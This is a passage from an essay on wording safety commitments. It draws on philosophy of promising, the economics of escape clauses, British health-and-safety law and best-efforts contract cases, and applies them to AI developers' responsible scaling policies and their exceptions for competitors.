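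Promises to try are also vague about how much trying is required. Pruss (2020) imagines that he has promised to try to email someone a paper tonight. His first attempt fails, the software reports that it has fixed the fault and offers to resend the message, and he presses "No" because he has already tried. Pruss calls this "vicious, surely". Someone who promises to try has to keep going while there is still a reasonable way to succeed. A company that ran one unsuccessful safety project and then sold the product anyway could not say that it had tried.

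Even with that standard, outsiders often cannot tell whether the promisor did enough. D'Cruz and Kalef concede that there is a "fudge factor", because it is very difficult to know whether one has tried one's utmost. By contrast, a person who promised outright and failed through weakness of will is plainly in the wrong. Liberman considers the problem especially serious for election promises, since voters want to be able to check whether politicians have kept them. It is also especially serious for safety commitments, because the company usually holds most of the evidence about its own efforts.

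### What a company controls

A company decides whether to release a product but only partly controls whether it is safe, because safety also depends on how customers use the product and, for AI models, on research problems that may prove harder than expected.

A company that promises to make its product "as safe as possible" is therefore much like the luger. It cannot guarantee complete safety, and promising it would encourage people to take fewer precautions. But a company that promises, "As far as possible, we will not sell this product until the safeguard works", is more like the car salesman. A company can nearly always choose not to sell something, so readers will wonder what could force it to sell, and the most likely answer is that it might want to sell before the safeguard works.

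The same test works for smaller commitments. An AI developer can't promise that nobody will ever steal its model weights, because that depends on the skill of the thieves, but it can promise not to train a model above a certain capability until its security has passed a specified test. Google DeepMind's "we aim to share information" with governments about a dangerous model is suspect because a company can simply send the information. If a law or a contract might forbid that, the company could name the exception and promise the rest.

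Many commitments involve both an act and an uncertain result, and a company should word the two separately. It might write, "We will do everything we can to build a safeguard that passes this test. We will not sell the product until it passes." Only the first sentence needs an effort clause. Meta's framework has roughly this structure, with an effort clause beside a promise to stop development.

A critic could reply that the people who promise to hold back a product do not really control whether it is held back. The managers who sign may have left in three years, and investors may have replaced them with people who want to sell. The signers' doubt is then about what somebody else will do rather than their own willpower, and Aquinas held that nobody can firmly bind himself to do what lies in another person's power. Waiting might also ruin the company, and its managers, like the piano student,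 cannot list every situation in which the sacrifice would be too great. "As far as possible" may then be the most they can honestly say, and the public may be better off with it than with a flat promise that the company later breaks.

This is a good reason for some companies not to make an unqualified promise, but a poor reason to choose "as far as possible". The promise is the company's as well as its current managers', and those managers can make it harder for their successors to abandon, for instance by writing it into contracts. If the successors sell because waiting has become expensive, the company will still have chosen to sell, whereas a reader of "as far as possible" would expect it to sell only if it had no choice. A company worried about the cost can state an exception, such as "unless waiting would make us insolvent", even if it cannot list every other hardship.

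An effort clause does have one advantage over a stated exception. The exception ends the duty, as Liberman points out, while someone who has promised to do what is possible must still do whatever remains possible. A company that uses a stated exception can keep this advantage by borrowing the idea of commutation and stating in advance what it will do instead. For example, if it sells early to avoid insolvency, it could be bound to sell only to customers it can supervise and to keep working on the safeguard until it passes the test.

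## Choosing between a firm rule and a rule with exceptions

A company that states an exception has to make sure it uses the exception only when justified. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for central banks and trade treaties, where governments make promises that nobody can force them to keep. In their models, much depends on the exit cost, which is what a company or government loses by using an escape clause or abandoning a commitment, such as money, customers, staff or the goodwill of regulators.

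### Why anyone would give up a choice

If a rule would require something sensible, a sensible person could choose to do it at the time without the rule. According to Stanley Fischer's *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, this argument made discretion look better than rules until 1977.

Kydland and Prescott pointed out in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that people decide what to do today partly by predicting what policymakers will do later. Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. If people were sure that it would never build dams there, they would live somewhere else. But they know that once the houses exist, the government will find it best to protect them. So they build the houses, and the government builds the dams. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that was best at the outset is no longer best when the time comes to carry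 it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

The problem can arise even if the government in the example weighs the whole future correctly every time it decides. By then the houses are already built, so it ignores how its own predictable behaviour influenced the people who built them.

A company that promises to hold back a product until its safeguard works wants engineers to join, customers to trust it and regulators to leave it alone. Once they do, the company has much of what the promise could bring, and selling early looks more attractive. People who foresee this will trust the promise less from the start, unless the company makes sure it would lose a lot by breaking it.

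Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party to a dispute can gain by visibly giving up some of its options. A general who destroys the bridge behind his army shows that it will have to fight. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, contrasts such physical barriers with "audience costs", which arise when other people see a breach and punish it. She compares a man who asks a woman over dinner how she would feel about marrying him with a couple who say yes in church in front of their relatives. After the dinner, the two may disagree about whether either of them promised anything. Most companies cannot physically prevent themselves from breaking a commitment, so they need other people who will see a breach and punish it.

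### Exceptions at a price

A firm rule to hold inflation at 2% would require central bankers to do so even during a war or a bank run. In 1989 Robert Flood and Peter Isard examined a compromise in which the central bank follows a simple rule in ordinary times and uses its discretion after an unusually large shock. But policymakers who may use discretion only in emergencies will want to use it at other times too.

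One solution is to let decision-makers override the rule but attach a penalty to doing so. In Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but can dismiss the banker if it accepts a penalty. Dismissal is worth the penalty only after an extreme shock, and the banker, knowing this, gives way when one occurs. A company could copy the arrangement by giving a safety officer a veto that the board can override only in public. The officer would win ordinary disputes and compromise in extreme ones, often making an override unnecessary.

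Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, apply the idea to treaties that keep tariffs low. Domestic industries sometimes press for protection much harder than usual, and no government can predict when. Let B be what a government would gain by raising tariffs this year, k the penalty for using the treaty's escape clause, and K the highest penalty it would pay rather than leave the treaty for good. The government then behaves as follows:

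- If B is less than k, it keeps its tariffs low.
- If B is at least k, and k is no more than K, it raises tariffs, pays the penalty and returns to the treaty afterwards.
- If B and k are both greater than K, it leaves.

Governments therefore use the clause constantly if the penalty is low, and the treaty collapses at the first severe shock if the penalty is very high. K is lower for governments that care less about the future, so they need a lower penalty. A government accepts the penalty without being forced to, because doing so visibly protects its reputation. The other governments tolerate its departure because they may want to use the clause themselves later.

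Governments' behaviour is broadly consistent with this. Under the main post-war trade agreement, a country that used the escape clause owed its trading partners compensation or faced retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner report 150 uses between 1950 and 1994. The antidumping clause allows duties on goods sold below fair value and requires no compensation, and governments invoked it over two thousand times from 1970. Negotiators of a later agreement made the escape clause easier to use by barring retaliation for the first three years of each use. Bown (2002) still counts only 20 uses in that agreement's first five years, compared with 333 antidumping measures in 1995–97 alone.

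The two clauses cover different situations, so ease of use may not explain the whole gap. But governments seem to prefer an easy exit to the one meant for their situation. For a company, the easy exit is often amending its own policy. If using the escape clause is burdensome and rewriting the policy is not, the company will rewrite the policy, so the burden has to apply to amendments as well.

### A worked example

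In an invented example, a company has promised not to sell a product until its safeguard works. In 90% of cases, circumstances are normal, and breaking the promise would gain the company 6 and harm others by 10. In the other 10%, circumstances are exceptional, perhaps because people urgently need the product. Keeping the promise would then cause a loss of 30, while breaking it would gain the company 20 and harm nobody.

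The company knows which case it is in and breaks the promise whenever its gain exceeds the exit cost. The expected loss in the table includes harm and any exit cost paid, but not the company's gains.

| Arrangement | Normal cases | Exceptional cases | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, or a free escape clause | Breaks the promise: harm of 10 | Breaks it: no harm | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 |
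| Firm rule, always kept | Keeps it: no harm | Keeps it: loss of 30 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 30 = 3 |
| Escape clause, exit cost 8 | Keeps it, since 6 is less than 8 | Breaks it and pays 8 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 |
| Escape clause, exit cost 5 | Breaks it, since 6 is more than 5: harm of 10, and pays 5 | Breaks it and pays 5 | 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 5 = 14 |
| Escape clause, exit cost 25 | Keeps it | Keeps it, since 20 is less than 25: loss of 30 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 30 = 3 |

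The clause works only if the exit cost is between 6 and 20. Those limits are the company's gains from breaking the promise in the two kinds of case. Within that range, the expected loss is a tenth of the exit cost, or 0.6 to 2, which is always lower than under the firm rule. Above 20, the company never uses the clause, and the loss is 3. Below 6, the exit cost doesn't deter the company in either kind of case, and the loss is 9 plus the exit cost.

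The loss is lowest when the exit cost is just above 6, but aiming for that would be risky because at 5.9 the loss would be 14.9. An exit cost of 12 gives a loss of 1.2, only slightly more than at 8, and leaves much more room for error. A company that is unsure of the figures should set the exit cost too high rather than too low.

An exit cost of 5 is worse than no commitment at all because the company still does the harm and also bears the cost. This assumes that the exit cost benefits nobody, as when good staff resign. If the company instead paid that amount to the people it had harmed, the loss would be 9 with an exit cost of 5, and zero with an exit cost of 8. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, similarly wants a penalty that hurts the policymaker but not the rest of society, such as a salary cut. A cost that falls only on shareholders might not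 deter a chief executive whose bonus depends on the launch.

The escape clause also makes the company more willing to commit at all. Without a commitment, it can expect to gain 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 20 = 7.4. A firm rule takes all of that away. A clause with an exit cost of 8 leaves it 0.1 × (20 − 8) = 1.2, so it gives up only 6.2. If public trust in the pledge is worth 7 to the company, it will accept the clause and refuse the firm rule. The public's choice is then between a loss of 0.8 with the clause and a loss of 9 with no commitment. Rosendorff and Milner think many trade agreements would have been politically impossible without escape clauses. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) also gives the cost of reneging as a key reason policymakers avoid strong commitments.

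### When people expect the company to use the clause

Obstfeld found that an escape clause can help cause the crisis it provides for. In his model, a government fixes its exchange rate but can devalue at a political cost. Workers agree their wages before they know whether it will. If they expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages to cover the price rises that would follow. Those wages raise unemployment if the government holds the rate, so a smaller shock is enough to make it devalue as the workers expected, even though the political cost of devaluing has not changed.

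Obstfeld illustrates this with numbers, measuring losses on a scale where zero is the best result any binding rule could achieve. In one example, the same political penalty for devaluing can lead to two outcomes. If people expect little devaluation, the government devalues 13.5% of the time and the loss is 1.90. If they expect more, it devalues 44.6% of the time and the loss is 2.65. A permanently fixed exchange rate would give a loss of 2.16, so the clause is better than a firm rule only if people believe the government will rarely use it. In another example, there are three possible outcomes, and the worst is almost as bad as having no rule.

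Something similar could happen to the company in the invented example. Suppose investors who expect it to sell early charge it more to finance a long wait, which raises its gain from breaking the promise in normal cases from 6 to 9. With an exit cost of 8, the company then keeps its promise in normal cases only if investors trust it. The expected loss is 0.8 if they do and 0.9 × (10 + 8) + 0.1 × 8 = 17 if they don't. With an exit cost of 12, the company would keep its promise in normal cases whatever investors believed, and the expected loss would be 1.2.

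Obstfeld suggests that it might be better to make devaluation prohibitively expensive where the bad outcome is a serious risk. He also doubts that anyone knows enough about a real economy to set the cost accurately. A company's board would probably have the same trouble.

### When outsiders cannot see the facts

So far the exit cost has been the same whatever the company's reason for leaving, so outsiders don't need to know whether the company's case is exceptional. They only need to see that it has left and incurred that cost, and the loss stays at 0.8. If outsiders could see the facts, they could excuse the company in exceptional cases and reduce the loss to zero.

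Real audiences often decide how harshly to punish a company after hearing its explanation. If they accept every explanation, the company can break its promise without penalty, and the loss is 9. If they reject every explanation and impose a penalty of 25, the company keeps its promise even when it should not, and the loss is 3. Lohmann expects voters to behave more like the second audience because millions of people cannot agree on a complicated list of excuses, while a small group of specialists may recognise a justified exception. Determining which audience a company faces requires evidence about how much reputation it loses in practice.

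An independent check can replace guesswork about whether an exception is justified. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) analyzes agreements that let governments set tariffs freely below a ceiling but require a costly investigation before they exceed it. The more harm a country's tariffs can do to others, the more the best agreement relies on investigation rather than discretion. By the same reasoning, a company might keep some discretion over minor parts of its safety policy but need outside approval to sell a dangerous product early.

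Suppose a check costs 4, replaces the other exit cost, and always recognises an exceptional case. If the company pays for the check, it will apply only in exceptional cases, and the expected loss is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. This holds even if the check wrongly approves a quarter of false claims, because a false claim would bring the company only 1.5 on average, less than the price of the check. If somebody else paid, the company would apply every time. The expected loss would then be 4 for the checks plus 0.9 × 0.25 × 10 = 2.25 for the harm, a total of 6.25, which is worse than under the firm rule.

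Many companies judge their own cases instead. If a company pays only for unjustified exits and decides for itself which exits are justified, it will never pay, and the loss goes back to 9. Charging for every exit avoids this, but managers can still deceive themselves. Suppose the exit cost is 8, and the company sometimes mistakes a normal case for an exceptional one and sells because it expects to gain 20. Each mistake causes a loss of 18. The firm rule is better if the company misjudges more than about 14% of normal cases.

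The company needs even better judgement if real exceptions are rarer. If they made up only 1% of cases, the firm rule would be better if the company misjudged more than about 1.2% of normal cases. Rosendorff and Milner note that arms control treaties have often had no escape clause, although some let a country withdraw after giving notice. They think leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over arms than over trade. A promise not to release something catastrophic may be closer to an arms treaty, since good reasons for breaking it should be very rare.

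A firm rule still requires judgement, because somebody must decide whether it applies, often under the kind of pressure that Karnofsky recalled at Anthropic.

### When the firm rule breaks

The expected loss of 3 under the firm rule assumes that the company gives up a gain of 20 whenever an exceptional case arises. If nothing holds the company to the rule, it will behave as if it had made no commitment, and the loss will be 9. Even the gold standard, which people often treat as a model of a firm rule, had ill-defined rules that governments did not follow, according to Fischer.

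A company might also keep its rule for years and then break it under pressure. Suppose each case lasts a year, and the company keeps its promise until the first exceptional year. After that nobody trusts the promise, and the company acts as if it had never made one. The expected loss is zero in the first year, 0.9 in the second and 3.1 in the fifth, and it keeps rising towards 9. An escape clause with an exit cost of 8 would have a lower expected loss from the second year onwards.

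The breach would cause no loss if everyone accepted it as reasonable and kept trusting the company, but they would have to agree afterwards on an exception that nobody had written down.

Rosendorff and Milner give much the same explanation for why Britain and Italy left the European exchange-rate system in 1992, arguing that it had become too strict about devaluations. In 1991, Obstfeld thought that Italy's persistent unemployment under the same system probably came from people expecting a devaluation. Both explanations may be right, since people are likely to doubt a promise that looks too strict to last.

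### When several companies make the same promise

Competition can make a previously adequate exit cost too low. If a rival starts taking a company's customers, the company's gain from breaking its promise in a normal case might rise from 6 to 12. An exit cost of 8 would then fail, with an expected loss of 17, and the range of exit costs that work would narrow to between 12 and 20. If competition pushed the gain above 20, no single exit cost could stop the company from breaking its promise in normal cases and still let it do so in exceptional ones.

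A free competitor clause makes this worse. Suppose five companies each have an exit cost of 8 but can leave at no cost once another has left. If their circumstances are independent, each company faces a 34% chance that at least one of the other four has a good reason to leave. It would then follow even when its own case was normal, which adds about 0.9 × 0.34 × 10 = 3.1 to its expected loss, more than the whole loss under a firm rule.

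Governments in a trade treaty have some protection against this, because they make their promises to each other and can demand compensation when one is broken. A company that makes a promise to the public owes its rivals nothing if it leaves, and they may welcome an excuse to leave too. The companies could agree that everyone who leaves must pay, including those who leave because a rival did. With an exit cost of 15, all five would still keep their promises in normal cases even if competition had raised the gain from leaving to 12, and each would have an expected loss of 1.5.

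## Wording a duty of effort: "as far as possible" in law

Philosophers find it hard to say how much effort a promise to try requires, but courts have to decide because many laws and contracts require someone to try rather than to succeed. Similar wording can require a lot of effort in one case and none in another, depending mostly on which test the court applies and which side has the burden of proof.

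### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

Section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every British employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer that fails to do so commits a crime. The Court of Appeal had already given the phrase a strict meaning in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, so it is harder to use as an excuse than it looks.

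That case concerned an underground road in a coal mine. According to a summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner who had not done so could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and could leave out a precaution only if that burden was in "gross disproportion" to the risk. A precaution is therefore still compulsory if the burden only somewhat outweighs the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less cost should count.

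Read literally, "as far as possible" is a stricter standard than the British phrase "reasonably practicable". A company that followed it would have to add every safeguard it physically could, whatever the price. Hardly any company means that, so readers have to guess where the real limit is. By contrast, "reasonably practicable" has a limit that a court can apply.

Guidance for inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, makes the test stricter in several ways. An employer's ability to afford a precaution is irrelevant, so a struggling company must meet the same standard as a rich one. An employer may not choose a much cheaper option that protects people less unless the better one is grossly disproportionate. Inspectors mostly compare what an employer does with established good practice instead of calculating costs and benefits. But HSE warns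 that even if everyone in an industry does something, it may still not be good practice. If the same rule applied to AI developers, a company could not defend leaving out a safeguard by saying that its rivals leave it out too.

The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* (1974) also requires an accused employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In 1975 a member of Parliament asked the government to move this burden of proof to the prosecution. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the minister, Harold Walker, refused and said that defendants would already have considered which precautions were practicable as part of their duty. An employer that never considered the question will find it hard to produce evidence later. The rule also spares the prosecution from finding evidence that only the employer holds.

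Employers sometimes succeed with this defence. ETUI-REHS, a European trade union research institute, criticised a case in which workers had not followed their instructions. Without asking why, the court concluded that the employer had done all that was reasonably practicable, because he could not have foreseen their actions.

### A calculation of gross disproportion

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding in any year and will operate for 25 years. The chance of an explosion in its lifetime is therefore about 1 in 4,000. HSE multiplies this by the number of people the explosion would hurt and by the value of preventing each death or injury, in 2003 prices.

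| Harm | People | Value of preventing one case | Benefit of removing the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the company would have to spend up to £9,283 to remove the risk. HSE multiplies that figure by a "disproportion factor", which is how many times greater than the benefit the cost must be before it is grossly disproportionate. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely here, so it concludes that the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. A company that wanted to use a smaller factor would have to justify it.

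The courts have never said what the factor should be. HSE has no formula for it either, though its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. With a factor of 2, the company in the example would have to spend only about £19,000.

The estimated chance of an accident matters at least as much. If the plant had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploding each year, the limit would rise to about £930,000. HSE notes that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and it makes the employer bear much of that uncertainty. On the original estimate, a £200,000 precaution would cost about 21.5 times the benefit. That is a little over twice the limit of 10 times the benefit, so the possible error is larger than the excess. HSE would not find this compelling evidence that the precaution was unreasonable unless the employer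 had already used the most pessimistic figures.

A company may refuse to spend £100,000 to eliminate an explosion that could kill 20 people, because the explosion is so unlikely. An AI developer would find the probability harder to estimate, since nobody has accident statistics for a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Two honest analysts might give probabilities that differ a hundredfold, and their spending limits would differ by as much. A developer could therefore justify almost any decision with such a calculation if nobody checked its assumptions. HSE does not let employers rely on a calculation alone. They can't use one to justify an intolerable risk, or to reject good practice unless their alternative is clearly at least as effective.

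### The European Commission's challenge

The European Commission thought the British qualification was unlawful. A 1989 European directive gives employers a duty to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work", with no mention of what is practicable. The Commission complained to Britain in 1997 and took it to court in 2005. The European Court of Justice's judgment in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007) sets out both sides' arguments.

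The Commission argued that an employer was responsible for any event at work that harmed its workers, even if the employer had not been careless. The directive let countries make exceptions only for unforeseeable circumstances beyond the employer's control, and for exceptional events whose consequences no amount of care could have avoided. British law also excused an employer when a precaution cost too much, whereas the directive's preamble says that safety should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations. The Commission also pointed out that Britain and Ireland had asked for their qualification during the negotiations and that a working party had rejected it.

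Britain replied that the directive required a safe workplace rather than a risk-free one, and left each country to choose how to hold employers liable. Britain had made employers criminally liable automatically, with one narrow defence. It thought this deterred them more than damages would, because they could insure against damages. It also cited its low number of workplace accidents, though that does not show that the wording of the law caused it.

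The court dismissed the case. It held that the directive created a general duty of safety without specifying any form of liability, so countries did not have to make employers liable for accidents that were not their fault. The permitted exceptions did not imply such liability, because they only clarified how much freedom countries had. The negotiations did not help the Commission either. Negotiators had suggested the qualification because an absolute duty would cause problems in countries such as Britain, whose courts had to interpret written law literally, so its omission did not show that they wanted liability without fault.

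The Commission also failed to show that Britain had made the duty itself too narrow because, the court said, it had not explained clearly enough what the duty required. The Commission had conceded that employers need not remove every risk, and that they might find some risks too small to need any precautions.

The court decided only that the Commission had not proved its case, not that the British wording complies with the directive. McDonald reports in *Being reasonable* that the court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, also supported dismissing the case but raised doubts about how wide the employer's defence could be.

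A company that promises to "ensure safety" without qualification faces the same difficulty as the Commission, because it cannot remove every risk and its promise therefore has an unstated limit. The Commission was mainly concerned with who should be responsible after an accident that the employer could not reasonably have prevented, and a company can deal with that separately. It could limit its safety promise to reasonably practicable precautions and add a promise, which needs no such limit, to compensate anyone its product injures, whether or not the company was at fault.

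### Best efforts in contracts

When companies will not guarantee a result in a contract, they often promise effort instead. American lawyers usually write "best efforts" and English ones "best endeavours" or "reasonable endeavours". English lawyers generally consider "reasonable" less demanding than "best", but the law firm HSF Kramer (2012) says the precise meaning of these phrases is open to much debate.

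In the leading American case, Bloor v Falstaff (1979), the brewer Falstaff had bought the Ballantine brand and promised to use its best efforts to keep sales high, because the seller would receive a royalty on every barrel. Falstaff later cut its spending on the brand to improve its own finances, and Ballantine's sales collapsed. The court held that Falstaff could give reasonable weight to its own interests and did not have to bankrupt itself, but could not pursue profit with no regard for Ballantine's sales. Once the seller's side had shown that Falstaff did not care how far sales fell, Falstaff had to prove that it could have done nothing significant to help without financial disaster. Falstaff lost because it could not prove this.

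In England, the airline Jet2 had a similar dispute with Blackpool Airport. Fenwick Elliott's *Jet2.com Ltd v Blackpool Airport Ltd* (2012) describes their 15-year agreement of 2005, in which both promised to use their best endeavours to promote Jet2's low-cost flights. For four years the airport handled Jet2's flights outside its normal opening hours, then refused to continue. The agreement did not mention opening hours, and staying open late was losing the airport money. The Court of Appeal ruled for Jet2 by two to one, because flights at those hours were essential to the airline's business. HSF Kramer reports that the airport still had to meet its obligation even though doing so was unprofitable.

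A promise of best endeavours does not always require a party to accept losses. According to Mondaq, one of the judges said that the nature and terms of the contract determine how far a party may consider its own finances. The trial judge had also refused to declare that the airport must accept such flights for the rest of the 15 years.

Contract law therefore makes more allowance for a company's finances than workplace safety law does. HSE ignores whether an employer can afford a precaution, while Falstaff could take its solvency into account. A company that promises "best efforts" on safety should say which approach it means, because it will probably be short of money when the question arises.

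An effort clause can also be too vague to enforce. Building Law Monthly's *Best endeavours* says that, after the Jet2 case, English courts will usually enforce one unless its goal is too vague or the parties have given no criteria for judging the effort. By that standard, "best efforts to pass this test" is much more likely to be enforceable than "best efforts to benefit humanity". Bebb's *If your contract has an endeavours clause on it* recommends listing the steps each side must take.

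### AstraZeneca's vaccine doses

In August 2020 the drug company AstraZeneca agreed to supply the European Union with 300 million doses of its Covid-19 vaccine. Agence Europe's *Court recognises AstraZeneca's violations of advance purchase agreement with European Commission* (2021) reports that 120 million were due in the first quarter of 2021, but only 30.2 million arrived. AstraZeneca's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, told an Italian newspaper that the company had "no obligations, just best efforts", according to EU Reporter. The company's lawyer later argued in court that it had never been obliged to deliver the full amount, DW (2021) reported.

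AstraZeneca's vaccine contract used the term "Best Reasonable Efforts" and defined it. The text, which the European Commission published, required the effort that a company of similar size and resources would make, given the urgent need for a vaccine. As the National Law Review pointed out, this is an objective standard. A definition based on AstraZeneca's own capacities would have been easier for the company to meet. The contract also named factories, including one in Britain run by Oxford Biomedica.

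The Commission sued, and a Brussels court gave a provisional ruling on 18 June 2021. The European Commission's *Belgian Court orders AstraZeneca to deliver vaccine doses to the EU* (2021) is the winning side's account, but it quotes the judgment at length. The court found that AstraZeneca had reserved the Oxford Biomedica site for Britain, even though its yield was twice that of the other factories, and that a "normally diligent and prudent" drug company would not have done this. AstraZeneca had also promised that it had no obligations that conflicted with the contract, and the court found that it had apparently broken that promise deliberately by giving Britain priority.

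The court ordered the company to deliver 50 million doses: 15 million by 26 July, 20 million by 23 August and 15 million by 27 September. The company would have to pay €10 for every dose it missed, up to €500 million. The Commission had asked for 90 million doses by the end of June and a penalty of €10 per dose for each day of delay.

Medical Xpress' *Court order on AstraZeneca falls short of EU demand* (2021) reported that both sides claimed victory. AstraZeneca had delivered more than 40 million doses since the end of March, which counted towards the 50 million, so it had fewer than 10 million left to deliver. Together with the first-quarter doses, the order covered 80.2 million of the 300 million. According to DW, a lawyer for the EU told reporters that AstraZeneca still had to do its best to deliver the other 220 million or so, but had no precise timetable. The two sides settled in September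 2021, so no court gave a final judgment.

Soriot was right that the company had not guaranteed a result, but the definition still let a judge compare its conduct with what a similar company would have done, and the judge could see from the contract which factories it might have used. The effort clause was much less useful for getting vaccines on time, because the first-quarter shortfall was almost three months old by the date of the ruling.

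### Promises that require nothing

An illusory promise, at the other extreme, leaves performance entirely to the wishes of the person making it, as in "I will sell you my car if I feel like it." Nothing the speaker does could break that promise, so it gives the listener nothing. A contract normally requires each side to give or promise something in return for what it gets, and an illusory promise does not count. A buyer who promised to pay in exchange for one would generally not be bound either.

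Courts often avoid this result by reading a duty of effort into the contract. In Wood v Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon (New York, 1917), a fashion designer gave an agent the exclusive right to sell her endorsements in return for half the profits. The agent had not expressly promised to do anything. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the agent had implicitly promised to make reasonable efforts, since otherwise the designer would have gained nothing from the deal. An effort clause can therefore strengthen a promise that would otherwise impose no duty.

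Most public safety pledges are not contracts, so a company should not expect a judge to fill the gaps in them. Readers can still ask what the company could do that would break the pledge. Nothing xAI did could break its statement that it "may notify" the police of an imminent catastrophe. "We will take the precautions we consider appropriate" is nearly as weak. A company would break it only by leaving out a precaution it considered appropriate, and outsiders could not know that it had.

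### Rewriting a vague sentence

A public effort clause needs four things if outsiders are to check it:

- **A named standard.** Gross disproportion is one, and the effort of a similar company is another. The second works poorly if all the similar companies are careless.
- **A burden of proof on the company.** The company should have to show that it could not reasonably have done more, as British employers must.
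- **A record of what it considered.** The company should write this before it acts, since it can easily invent reasons afterwards.
- **An outside judge.** AstraZeneca's own view was that it had met its obligations, and the Commission needed a court to overrule it.

Suppose an AI developer has written, "We will make our models as safe as possible before release." It could replace this with:

> Before we release a model, we will adopt every measure that would make it harder to use the model to build a biological weapon, unless we show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The cost may include revenue we lose while adding the measure, but our ability to afford it is irrelevant. We will record every measure we considered, its estimated cost and effect, and our reasons for any rejection. An outside assessor that we have named in advance and cannot dismiss because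 of its findings will review this record before release. If the assessor decides that we have not justified rejecting a measure, we will adopt that measure before release.

This version is longer and covers only one danger. A company cannot list its options for making a model "safe" in general, so it would need a similar paragraph for each of the other dangers.

The burden of proof partly makes up for the missing accident statistics. A developer that doesn't know how much a measure would reduce the risk can't show that the measure's cost is grossly disproportionate, so it has to adopt the measure. Taken too far, this would oblige it to adopt useless measures because nobody had studied them. The developer could avoid that by letting the assessor disregard any measure with no plausible benefit. It could also follow HSE by starting from a published list of good practice and doing the calculations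 only for measures not on the list.

The rewritten clause still governs only how hard the developer tries, and a model could remain very dangerous even after the developer has taken every proportionate measure. HSE's guidance has a similar limit. In rare cases where a business could not achieve its essential purpose without a particular design, HSE could not block the business by rejecting that design. It could only ask how to reduce the risks. The developer therefore needs a separate, unconditional promise not to release a model that fails a stated safety test.

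## Wording an exception for competitors: the AI developers' clauses

A promise not to release a dangerous model is hardest to keep after a rival has released one. Several AI developers have therefore written an exception for this case into their safety policies, and some of their advisers have suggested wording. The exceptions differ in what a rival must do to trigger them and what the company must do after using them.

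### Two reasons for letting a rival's conduct count

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which set out the case for policies like Anthropic's, gives one reason for such an exception. If careful developers stop when their models become too dangerous, careless ones can take the lead by carrying on, and the pause may even increase the risk. Karnofsky gave the same reason in his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He thought that any safety rule would be extremely hard to enforce on everyone, and that enforcing it on only some developers could put the responsible ones at a disadvantage.

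OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a different reason. A rival's model without safeguards could raise the risk to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would do less to reduce it. For example, if anyone can already get one model to help build a weapon, a second model that refuses may protect few people.

These reasons justify different exceptions. A company that fears losing its lead has a reason to keep developing models, but not to remove the filters from the ones it sells. If a company's filter has become pointless, that is a reason to relax the filter, but not to train a more dangerous model. Neither company has a good reason to relax the security of its model weights. Karnofsky points out that careless groups can also gain an advantage by stealing a model, so a company worried about such groups should guard its weights more closely as they catch up.

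### Four versions of the clause

METR's version lets a developer continue scaling (making its models more capable) past the point of safety if it believes that other developers' scaling poses an unacceptable risk and it has exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer must tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is using the clause and that its scaling "is no longer safe". It must also keep testing its models and working with governments on limits that would bind every developer.

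The most useful part of METR's clause is the admission it requires. Few chief executives would want to tell their staff and a government that their own product poses an immediate risk of catastrophe, so they would be unlikely to use the clause for a small commercial gain. However, the clause does not require the company to inform the public, and "exhausted other avenues" is hard to check. A company could list its meetings with legislators and claim it could do nothing more.

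Karnofsky's one-sentence version lets a company stop following its commitments if someone who does not follow them is close to building more capable models. He offered it only as the general idea and referred readers to METR for fuller wording, which he reproduced in a note. A company that copied the short version could drop all its commitments at once, including those unrelated to the race, without having to explain why. It could do this before the rival had built anything, let alone anything dangerous.

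Karnofsky hoped this situation was not imminent, because a small number of developers interested in such commitments seemed likely to build the next generation's best models. He also expected any given capability to become cheaper over time, which would bring in more developers and make it less likely that they all followed the same rules. A clause that any outsider can trigger will therefore become easier to use as the industry grows.

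Before 2026, section 7.1.7 of Anthropic's policy covered the case where a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, on the ground that this would add only a little to the risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate. This clause is probably the advance warning that Karnofsky mentioned in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

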